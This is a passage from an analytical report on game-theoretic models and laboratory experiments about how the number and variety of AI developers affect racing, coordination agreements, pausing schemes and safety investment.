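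*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the prospect of a larger catastrophe deters nobody from deploying, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. This holds only if each player faces the same risk whoever deploys. A firm that can make its own system safer than its rivals' has a reason to care how bad a catastrophe would be.

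Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that an extra developer could lower the risk if it is a government project that puts safety before speed. Such a project could also encourage private firms to be more careful. It helps because its goals differ from those of the other developers. Similarly, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

### Labs that bring their own computing power

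A new lab often brings new investors and new chips instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Gan's model covers this case. Each lab has its own computing power and decides how much to spend on capability research. A month's delay costs a lab a small amount because it has to wait for its payoff, and it also reduces its chance of winning the market. The lab bears the whole of this cost, but it counts only one Nth of the reduction in danger, where N is the number of labs. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

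Nr + κ(N − 1)π

r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly the market rewards an early arrival (7.5% a month) and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. For three labs, π is one-half and the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The threshold is 5.0% for two labs and 10.6% for four. Under a common rule for all the labs, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify a month's delay.

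| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. When he started from 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

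The table also assumes that the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the reward for speed peaks at three labs and then falls, because more labs divide the prize. Each lab may then slow down as others join. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises, because the danger each new lab adds outweighs the extra caution.

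Gan's result on openness bears more directly on variety. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all of them equally. Each lab would then take into account all the danger it added, and the labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. Adding an open-weight developer to a group of closed labs doesn't have this effect, because the closed labs can use its findings and keep their own private. Gan notes that publication delays, private research and foreign rivals would also weaken the effect. The danger in his model is AI escaping human control, so the model leaves out misuse of what the labs publish.

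He is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about a single lab's restraint. Rivals may slow down or speed up in response, depending on the size of the prize. In his main scenario, when one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

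### When rivals build similar systems

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms and varies only how similar their technology is, so the effect of variety can be separated from the effect of number. Each firm can release its product now or test it first and release it later. Similar products tend to be either both safe or both unsafe. If only one firm releases now and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

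Suppose each product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal whether it is. A firm with the market to itself earns 100 from a safe product in each of two periods, but loses 85 on an unsafe one before it is withdrawn. A firm that releases now, without its rival, can expect to lose 11 in the first period, since 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 85 = −11. If the rival also releases now, they share the market and each can expect to lose 5.5. The firms' combined profit would be highest if both waited.

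But if both products are safe, an early firm keeps 80% of the later market instead of 50%, which is worth 30 to it. The correlation between the products determines how likely both are to be safe.

| Correlation of safety | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from being early | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 4.8 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 28% | 8.4 | Both wait or both release now |
| 1 | 40% | 12.0 | Both release now |

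When the correlation is 0.5, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait. Otherwise it releases early, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

The race is more likely when firms use similar technologies, because a firm with a safe product can then expect its rival's product to be safe too. If the technologies differ, the rival may fail its test and leave the firm with the whole market, so reaching the market first matters less. A developer with a non-standard architecture could therefore make releases less rushed, even if it had no evidence to offer. Choi and colleagues found the same tendency when tests are imperfect.

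They also found the opposite problem, where fewer firms release than would maximize the firms' joint profit. If testing reveals little and the products are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, so that it can learn from its rival's experience whether its own product is safe. The public may still prefer the delay if an unsafe product would do great harm. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which a developer can't do once it has published an AI system's weights.

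### One developer can be enough

Some harmful steps need only one developer to take them. Releasing the weights of a model that helps people make weapons is an example. Suppose each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of taking such a step. All of them refrain with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of taking the step, the chance that at least one takes it is 23% with five developers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. To keep the overall chance at 5% with twenty developers, each would have to be about a twentieth as likely to take the step, a 0.26% chance.

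Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even if everyone cares only about the common good, a group whose members each act on their own judgment will act more often than is best, because the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. If developers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of five developers overestimates by 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.9.

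A varied group's errors are more independent, which makes a majority vote or an average more accurate but also makes it more likely that at least one developer acting alone will take a harmful step. Suppose instead that errors are shared: one decision in ten comes with misleading evidence, and developers take the harmful step half the time in those cases and never otherwise. Each developer still has a 5% chance of taking it overall, but the chance that at least one of twenty does so is only 10%, because their mistakes fall on the same decisions. If the same five developers decided by majority vote, and each had an independent 5% chance of voting for the harmful step, it would go ahead only 0.12% of the time.

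*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the other side, and having more developers does also make it more likely that at least one will take a useful step. If each developer has a 5% chance of publishing evidence of a danger that the rest would prefer to hide, twenty developers are nearly three times as likely to reveal it as five. But if every developer must consent to a good proposal, and each of the twenty has a 5% chance of objecting, they will block it 64% of the time. Developers should probably be free to warn the public on their own but need wider agreement for steps that nobody can undo.

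### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that separate efforts can combine into shared protection. On a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of dyke, everyone's safety depends on the lowest stretch, so this is a **weakest link** case. Cuts in carbon emissions work by **summation**, because every tonne counts equally. When several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the most accurate one matters, so this is a **best shot** case.

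If each developer's effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the expected results are as follows.

| Developers | Lowest effort | Average effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| 5 | 17 | 50 | 83 |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 95 |

Protecting dangerous model weights from theft is a weakest-link problem if a thief can choose which developer to rob, because safety then depends on the developer with the weakest security. Adding a developer can't raise that minimum and may lower it. Finding a way to detect deception in models is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the most successful effort determines the result, so another developer can only help, provided that whoever finds a method publishes it. Preventing everyday misuse is closer to a summation problem, in which every developer's effort adds to the total. The effect of a new developer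 then depends on whether it attracts new users or takes them from a more careful company.

When developers vary more, the lowest effort among them tends to be lower and the highest tends to be higher. If ten developers' efforts all lie between 40 and 60, the expected lowest is 42 and the expected highest is 58, compared with 9 and 91 for the wider range in the table. An unusual lab may have the worst security in the industry and also discover the best safety test. Combining a minimum security standard with publication of safety research would keep more of the benefit of variety than either measure would alone.

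Hirshleifer also found that free riding is less severe for a weakest link than for summation, and more severe for a best shot. The owner of the lowest stretch of dyke can't rely on anyone else's, but when one good shot is enough, people are tempted to leave it to others. However, the dyke owner lives on the island and would be flooded too, while an AI developer whose stolen model mostly harms strangers has less reason to repair its security.

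### The case against merging

If fewer rivals are safer, governments could encourage developers to merge. Armstrong and colleagues considered this the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But their model values a safe win equally whoever wins, so it ignores what the winner does with its power. A project with the only advanced AI could use it to entrench its leaders, or the government that controlled them. A merger would end the race, but it would also remove the checks that competition provides. With several developers, dissatisfied staff and customers can go elsewhere, rivals can expose abuses, and officials can check one company's claims against another's.

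One reply is that courts, a legislature and outside auditors could supervise a single public project more easily than several private ones. This depends on those institutions staying independent of a project that might become more capable than they are. Another reply is that competition may not keep power dispersed for long. Choi and colleagues describe how a lab whose own models speed up its research could pull steadily further ahead. If that happened, a race among many labs would also end with one winner, and probably a less careful one.

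Foreign rivals further complicate the case for merging developers. If all the American developers pooled their computing power, their lead over China might grow and give them time to be careful. But China might respond by speeding up, and a larger lead would help only if the merged project used it to slow down.

Governments may be able to gain some of the safety of having fewer developers without reducing their number. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know nobody's capability, s = µ/(en), safety depends on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Ten developers with an enmity of 0.4 are as careful as four with an enmity of 1. Profit-sharing, shared access to the winner's technology or guarantees about how the winner may use it could all reduce enmity by making it less bad to lose.

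## Models of agreements: how many developers will join and comply

The race models imply that developers would often gain if they all slowed down together. But each developer is tempted to stay out of an agreement to do so, or to join and then cheat. Both temptations usually grow with the size of the group. How fast they grow depends on how soon members notice cheating, what they can do about it, and how much a disaster would hurt the cheater.

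### Olson's small groups and Ostrom's commons

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit every member. Suppose safety tests cost 10 and are worth 60 in total to developers, shared equally. With three developers, each would get 20, so any one of them would gain by paying for the tests alone. With ten, each would get only 6, so none would gain by paying the full cost. Olson added that large groups cost more to organise and that their members hardly notice when one of them contributes nothing. He expected large groups to succeed mainly through coercion or through benefits that only contributors receive.

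The example assumes that developers share a fixed benefit, so each gets less as more join. If avoiding a disaster is instead worth 20 to each developer however many there are, any one of ten developers would still gain by paying 10, although it may wait for another to pay. Olson's points about organising and noticing therefore apply to AI safety better than his point about shares of the benefit.

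In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a benefit of the kind Olson had in mind. A broker would help labs share chips and data, spend its fees on safety research, and exclude labs that made deals without going through it. Exclusion should hurt more when there are few labs, because each is almost certain to want further deals with the others. The scheme backfires if the research it pays for also makes AI more capable.

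The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered the pessimists in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which describes communities that shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, monitoring that took little effort, and penalties that started small. Larger systems often consisted of small groups nested inside bigger ones, so success didn't depend on size alone.

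AI developers lack some of these advantages. Villagers can count cows, but a developer can't easily see what a rival is training. Open-weight models also make it unclear who belongs to the group.

### What holds a price cartel together

The textbook example of a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps out of its own interest, is a price cartel. Suppose n equal firms charge a high price and share a total profit of 1 in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and a price war then leaves everyone with nothing. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one. Staying loyal is worth (1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1/(n(1 − δ)), and cheating is worth 1. The cartel can last only if

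δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The required weight rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.83 for six, because each new member reduces the reward for complying but not the reward for cheating.

Several of the assumptions don't carry over to AI safety. A firm that cuts its price harms only its rivals, whereas a developer that breaks a safety agreement may cause a disaster that ruins its own business too. Rivals see a price cut immediately, but they may not discover a secret training run for months. A price war also leaves the cheater with no profit, while developers that go back to racing may still earn a great deal, so the threat of a race is a weaker deterrent. The table shows the effect of changing the first two assumptions, one at a time. In the last column, a cheater expects to lose 0.5 from the disaster it might cause.

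| Firms | Weight needed in the standard cartel | If cheating stays hidden for a second period | If a possible disaster costs the cheater 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With the shared risk, six developers need no more patience than three ordinary cartel members.

### When a disaster would hurt both firms

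*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a full model of the shared disaster. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow with the distance above it. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by less, with its rival's.

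Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, the leader slows down or stops until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the same speed as the threshold.

Suppose a firm's profit grows by 30% a year from its own full-speed development and shrinks by 20% a year from its rival's. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the yearly risk from being above it is the same however far above it a firm is. If both firms race instead of pacing (developing at the speed of the threshold), each firm's profit grows 5 percentage points faster, which is half of 30 − 20. If one firm paces while its rival races, its profit grows 15 points slower than if it also raced. This is half of 30, because the rival's progress lowers its growth by the same amount either way. The boundaries between the three regions are at 5 and 15 points.

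| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Which pattern is an equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Racing pays both firms more, even with the risk |
| 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither will slow down if its rival always races |
| Above 15% | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival always races |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. Faster safety research lowers both limits because firms give up less by waiting for the threshold to rise. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the limits would be 2% and 6%.

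Even in the pacing pattern, firms keep racing if capabilities start far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would lose them too much profit. An agreement may therefore need to begin before capabilities get that far ahead. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to the public, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

### Hidden progress and larger groups

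Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys a new capability after a fixed delay, and that the capability stays secret until then. A cheater can race throughout the delay while its rival still paces. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that it never loses.

In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 12% a year, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 3 months when the risk is 5.2%, 17 months at 6% and nearly 8 years at 10%. Pacing can survive any delay if the risk is above 15%, and no delay if it is below 5%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, report on a company's internal progress before release.

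The model has only two firms, and the paper doesn't extend the three regions to more. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has a result that holds for any number of firms, as a footnote explains. In its model, firms can stop development for good but can't slow down, and the danger ends when everyone has stopped. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, no equilibrium takes them past a certain level of capability, at which tied firms no longer gain enough from getting ahead to justify the risk. At that level, a firm left alone would choose to stop. If two are left, each knows that the other will stop once it does, and the same reasoning extends step by step to the whole group.

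But the level itself can depend on the number of firms. In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that also grows with capability. With n firms instead of two, the incentive to advance is β + γ(1 − 1/n), where β is how fast the prize grows and γ is how sensitive the shares are to capability. With their values of β = 0.3 and γ = 1, five firms would accept 38% more risk than two before stopping, and ten would accept 9% more than five.

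The backward reasoning also requires every firm to see the others stop and to trust that they will. It can be an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes if they are slow to learn whether the other has stopped, or if each suspects that the other never will. Faster detection can do harm at first, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. Trust is harder to establish in a larger group.

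More generally, results from two-player models may not hold for larger groups. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, sees a huge difference between a prisoner's dilemma with two players and one with three. In theory, patient players can sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish cheats. But punishment usually also hurts the punishers, so they may prefer to forgive the cheat and negotiate again. When the model allows for such renegotiation, three or more players may be unable to sustain full cooperation, however patient they are.

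### Why stable coalitions can stay small

The discussion so far has assumed that every developer is part of the agreement. If joining is voluntary, an agreement is stable only when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies these two conditions to treaties and finds that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

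A chapter published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through a version with identical countries, but the model could equally describe developers. Suppose each unit of safety effort by any developer is worth 1 to every developer, and a developer that makes an effort of q bears a cost of q²/2. A developer outside the agreement considers only its own benefit and chooses an effort of 1. Members also consider one another's benefits, so each member of an agreement among k developers chooses an effort of k.

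With N developers in all, a member of the group gets N − k + k²/2. If it leaves, the others reduce their efforts to k − 1, and it gets N − 3k + k² + 3/2. Staying is at least as good only if

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0

which is true for groups of up to three. Outsiders, meanwhile, have no reason to join a group that already has two members. Stable agreements therefore have two or three members, and if a developer joins when it is indifferent, they have three. N has dropped out of the condition, so the agreement doesn't grow when more developers enter the industry, and it achieves a shrinking share of what full cooperation would.

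| Developers | Members of the stable agreement | Share of the possible gain it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 20 | 3 | 3% |

The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members do less. In a large group with much to gain, that punishment is too small to outweigh what a member saves by leaving. Depending on the assumed costs and benefits, a stable group can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, most of them join a treaty only if cooperation would gain them little.

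The model fits AI only loosely. It assumes developers are identical, but they differ, and the ones that gain most from an agreement are more likely to join. It also adds up everyone's efforts, which doesn't suit weakest-link problems such as securing model weights. And it leaves out the possibility that customers will move to developers outside the agreement, which would make staying out more attractive.

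Full membership can also hide the problem. Barrett points out that countries may all join and obey a treaty because it requires very little. Such a treaty can still be better than a more demanding one with fewer members. In the FAO chapter's example with ten countries, three members each reduce pollution by 120 units and the seven non-members each reduce it by 40. If all ten reduced it by 64, the total reduction would be the same, but the combined net benefit would rise from 57,200 to 58,880 because each country's last units of reduction are the most expensive. Barrett considers these broad but shallow treaties especially suitable when wider participation lowers the total cost.

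### Agreements that start only when enough have joined

A minimum-participation clause delays an agreement until a set number of parties have joined, much like the refundable pledges described earlier.

In the same ten-country example, each country gets 3,800 without a treaty and 20,000 if all ten cooperate fully. Without a clause requiring a minimum number of members, the treaty stops at three. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten join, each country must choose between 20,000 and 3,800, so joining is an equilibrium. But if one country refuses, the other nine could replace the treaty with one that requires only nine members. They would get 16,600 each, and the country that refused would get 32,600. A country that expects this has a reason to refuse, so the clause works only if the others would really give up on any treaty.

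A clause that requires every developer to join gives each one a veto, including any that doesn't believe in the danger. A lower minimum number of members avoids this. If the treaty needs six members and exactly six join, each gets 8,800, and would fall back to 3,800 if it left before the treaty took effect. But the four outsiders get 15,800 each, so the parties may spend a long time arguing over who has to be a member.

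Penalties for outsiders can help persuade countries to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. Barrett explains that such sanctions can make joining a coordination game, in which each country wants to join once enough others have. He also argues that a threat strong enough to keep countries in a treaty will be strong enough to make them obey it, since a member gains no more by breaking a rule than by leaving. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

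Parties may also be more willing to join if they can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit training computation, and recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond in time if an outsider started building one. A longer notice period would keep the agreement in place for longer after a member lost faith in it, but might discourage countries from signing.

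### Pausing when any model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes an agreement under which AI developers pause work only when someone finds a danger. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research. The other developers do the same once they are told. The developer and outside experts then investigate, and work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold.

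| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor hired by all of them | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because nobody can enforce it and a single developer outside it might cause severe harm. A contract is stronger, but developers could still break it and pay the fine, and a direct agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law. They consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible. They also think the law should eventually require pauses.

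Membership costs more as the group grows, because each failure interrupts every member with a similar model. If each developer's model independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 27% with three members and 65% with ten. Members therefore have a reason to share safety methods, since a rival's failure costs them money too, but cautious developers also have a reason to keep careless ones out.

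Variety among members causes further difficulties. Developers must be able to restrict access to models they have already released, so Alaga and Schuett say that participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models. An open-weight developer would have to change its business to join. Alaga and Schuett also leave open what counts as a similar model, so it is unclear whether a developer with an unusual architecture would have to stop. Developers may want to trigger a pause to catch up with rivals or, if they are ahead, to hold them back. Using different auditors may reveal more kinds of failure, but it will make it harder for members to agree on what counts as failing.

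In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought American developers wouldn't pause long enough for Chinese companies to catch up. That is much harder to assume now, because by Raschka's measure the best Chinese model is about three months behind. Even a short pause could let Chinese developers catch up if they didn't join.

### Is restraint easier than the prisoner's dilemma suggests?

All these schemes would have an easier task if developers preferred to pause whenever their rivals did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that many of them should. Suppose the winner of the race gains W if its AI is safe, but with probability p it loses control, which costs everyone D. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is therefore better when

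p > W/(W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% makes the game a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. It has two equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both race, and both prefer the first. Fudenberg and Koh quote two company leaders, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's pause policy also depends on what its competitors release.

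In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what stops a few rich and powerful people who say they fear AI from agreeing to slow down. She names Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk, and doubts that they have made their best effort. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also counts universities, open-source communities and countries, a large and growing group that no member can coordinate. Grace's smaller group is the relevant one for an agreement about the most expensive training runs, and the larger group for rules about how people use widely available models.

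The essay quotes an objection from Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash argues that a country attacked with nuclear weapons can strike back, but one that loses the race to a safe superintelligence can't, so it dare not pause. The essay replies that the minimum risk, W/(W + D), doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. This is correct, but the worse it is to lose, the more a developer needs to trust its rival before pausing. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a disaster is worth −9 and the risk of disaster is 20%. A developer should pause if it thinks its only rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is worth −3, that threshold rises to 62%.

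The number of rivals matters more. If the penalty for losing is 1 and everyone who races has an equal chance of winning, each rival must be about 80% likely to pause when there are five developers, and 91% likely when there are ten. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who doubts that such trust could last, because a few months' lead might be decisive and breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that companies can't make credible promises without outside enforcement and that countries may sign an agreement while continuing in secret.

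Developers also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause or to race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. Some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. Depending on the costs, both states pause, both race, or either outcome is possible. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing becomes more attractive to both when winning brings less of an advantage or when neither is sure that superintelligence is possible.

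All of these calculations use the risk that developers perceive, and developers with different paradigms perceive different risks. In the essay's model, with a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk at 20% will pause if it trusts the others. One that puts it at 5% will race even if it is certain everyone else will pause. Each additional developer with independent views makes it more likely that at least one puts the risk below the model's 10% threshold for pausing, which gives the others less reason to pause.

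## Experiments on group size, group decisions and AI races

Experiments can test parts of these theories because a researcher can change only the number of players in a game. The players are usually students or online volunteers who earn a few dollars or pounds for an hour or two. Executives at an AI developer have far more at stake, take advice from engineers and lawyers, and can talk to their rivals. The size of an effect in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size among developers. Experiments are better at showing whether an incentive that matters in theory affects people's behavior at all, and whether cooperation can fail even when the rules are simple and everyone knows them.

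### Contributions to a shared good

Olson expected large groups to free ride more than small ones. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested this in 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and earned 1 cent for each token they kept. In most of the experiments, each token given to a shared account paid every group member, including the giver, either 0.3 or 0.75 cents. Giving always cost the giver money, so a purely selfish player would give nothing.

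When a token given to the group paid each member 0.75 cents, group size had no discernible effect on the share of tokens that students gave. At 0.3 cents, the groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share than the groups of 4 and 10. Students in the groups of 100 gave 30% to 40% of their tokens, even though in the later rounds about two in five did not log in and were counted as giving nothing.

The set-up favours large groups because each token given produces more in total. A token that pays each member 0.3 cents produces 1.2 cents in a group of 4 and 30 cents in a group of 100. If everyone gave everything instead of nothing, each member would gain 10 cents a round in the smaller group and $14.50 in the larger one. When Isaac and colleagues ran groups of 40 in which a token paid each member only 0.03 cents, or 1.2 cents in total, contributions fell to the low levels seen in groups of 4. In an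 earlier experiment, Isaac and Walker also found that groups of 10 gave less than groups of 4 only if each member's return shrank as the group grew.

The number of members therefore seems to matter less than whether each member's benefit shrinks as others join. These results give little reason to think that newcomers would make developers less willing to pay for something they can all use, such as a published method for detecting deception in AI models.

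Most of the students played over several days or weeks for an unusual reward, up to three extra points on their course grade. Three groups of 40 that played for cash, about $20 each person, gave even more, so the reward probably doesn't explain the result. But contributions fell as the rounds went on, from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8% in two groups of ten that played 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19% in one that played 60. Developers' behavior in the first few months of a pact may therefore be a poor predictor of their later behavior.

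### Matching the least careful member

When a thief can choose whose model weights to steal, security depends on the least careful developer. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied weakest-link problems of this kind with groups of 14 to 16 students. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the game. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

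0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else in the group chose 1 earned only $0.10.

When all the others choose an effort of 7, a student who chooses less earns less, so the students' interests don't conflict as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the lowest effort in each of the seven large groups was 1 from the fourth round onwards, and 72% of the students had dropped to 1 within ten rounds. When students played in fixed pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7.

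Weber (2006) collected results from several experiments with versions of this game in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. The last column below adds a calculation from the payoffs above, for a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half, so a player needs more confidence in each of them as the group grows.

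| Players | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the harm occurs as groups grow from two players to six, and the number of frontier developers is roughly in that range. Unlike these players, developers can talk to one another. Weber cites evidence that talking helps small groups, but that large groups still struggle even when they can talk.

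Removing the cost of effort helped more, but only temporarily. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 84% of the students chose 7, the highest effort, straight away, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% of them fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just seen the whole group do well. A government that paid for developers' security might therefore get high standards from all of them, then lose those standards soon after it stopped paying. It would also have to deal with a developer that doesn't care about theft, whereas every student in the game wanted the group's lowest effort to be high.

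### Groups that grow slowly

Weber then tried to build a large group that coordinated well. He had 12 students at a time play a game with the same structure, in which the best outcome paid $0.90 a round. In five sessions, all 12 played from the start, and none of those groups kept its lowest effort above 1. In other sessions, two students started and the others joined later, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance, until all 12 were playing.

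In some of these sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort anyone in the group chose in each earlier round, and the existing players knew this. Several of these groups stayed above the lowest possible effort of 1 as they grew to 12 people, and some stayed at 7. In other sessions, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and all of those groups ended up at 1. Starting small therefore helped only when the existing players were confident that newcomers knew how the group had behaved.

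*Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) found a similar pattern in a contribution game, where members can gain by free riding. Slow growth produced more cooperation than fast growth and left both old and new members better off. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players of a weakest-link game could leave their group or merge it with another, and larger groups had more to gain. In most communities, large, well-coordinated groups formed around small groups that had set a standard of full effort. Players who had doubted at first came to follow that standard.

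These results favour starting an AI pact with a few developers, publishing how well they comply, and admitting others gradually. But Weber's students couldn't lower the group's result while they waited to join, whereas an AI developer outside a pact already has models that someone could steal or misuse. Slow admission may teach newcomers good habits, but in the meantime it leaves the least careful developers outside the pact.

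### Restraint without an agreement

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, studied groups that had no agreement. Each subject ran a firm in a market with two, three, four or five sellers. They chose how much to produce each round and couldn't talk to each other. The firms earn the most as a group if they all limit production, because a smaller supply keeps the price high, but each can earn more by producing extra.

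Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. The firms' joint profit is highest when they produce 50 units in total. If each firm instead maximizes its own profit given the others' output, n firms produce 100n/(n + 1) units in total. That is 67 for two firms, 75 for three, 80 for four and 83 for five.

In the experiment, pairs of firms sometimes colluded to limit output. Markets with three firms tended to produce about as much as expected if each firm followed its own self-interest, and those with four or five firms never colluded and often produced more than that. This fits the cartel formula in the previous section, in which every extra member makes cheating more tempting. The experiment is also the nearest laboratory equivalent to AI developers slowing down while watching their rivals. However, limiting output would have hurt the firms' customers, whereas a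 slower AI race might protect the public.

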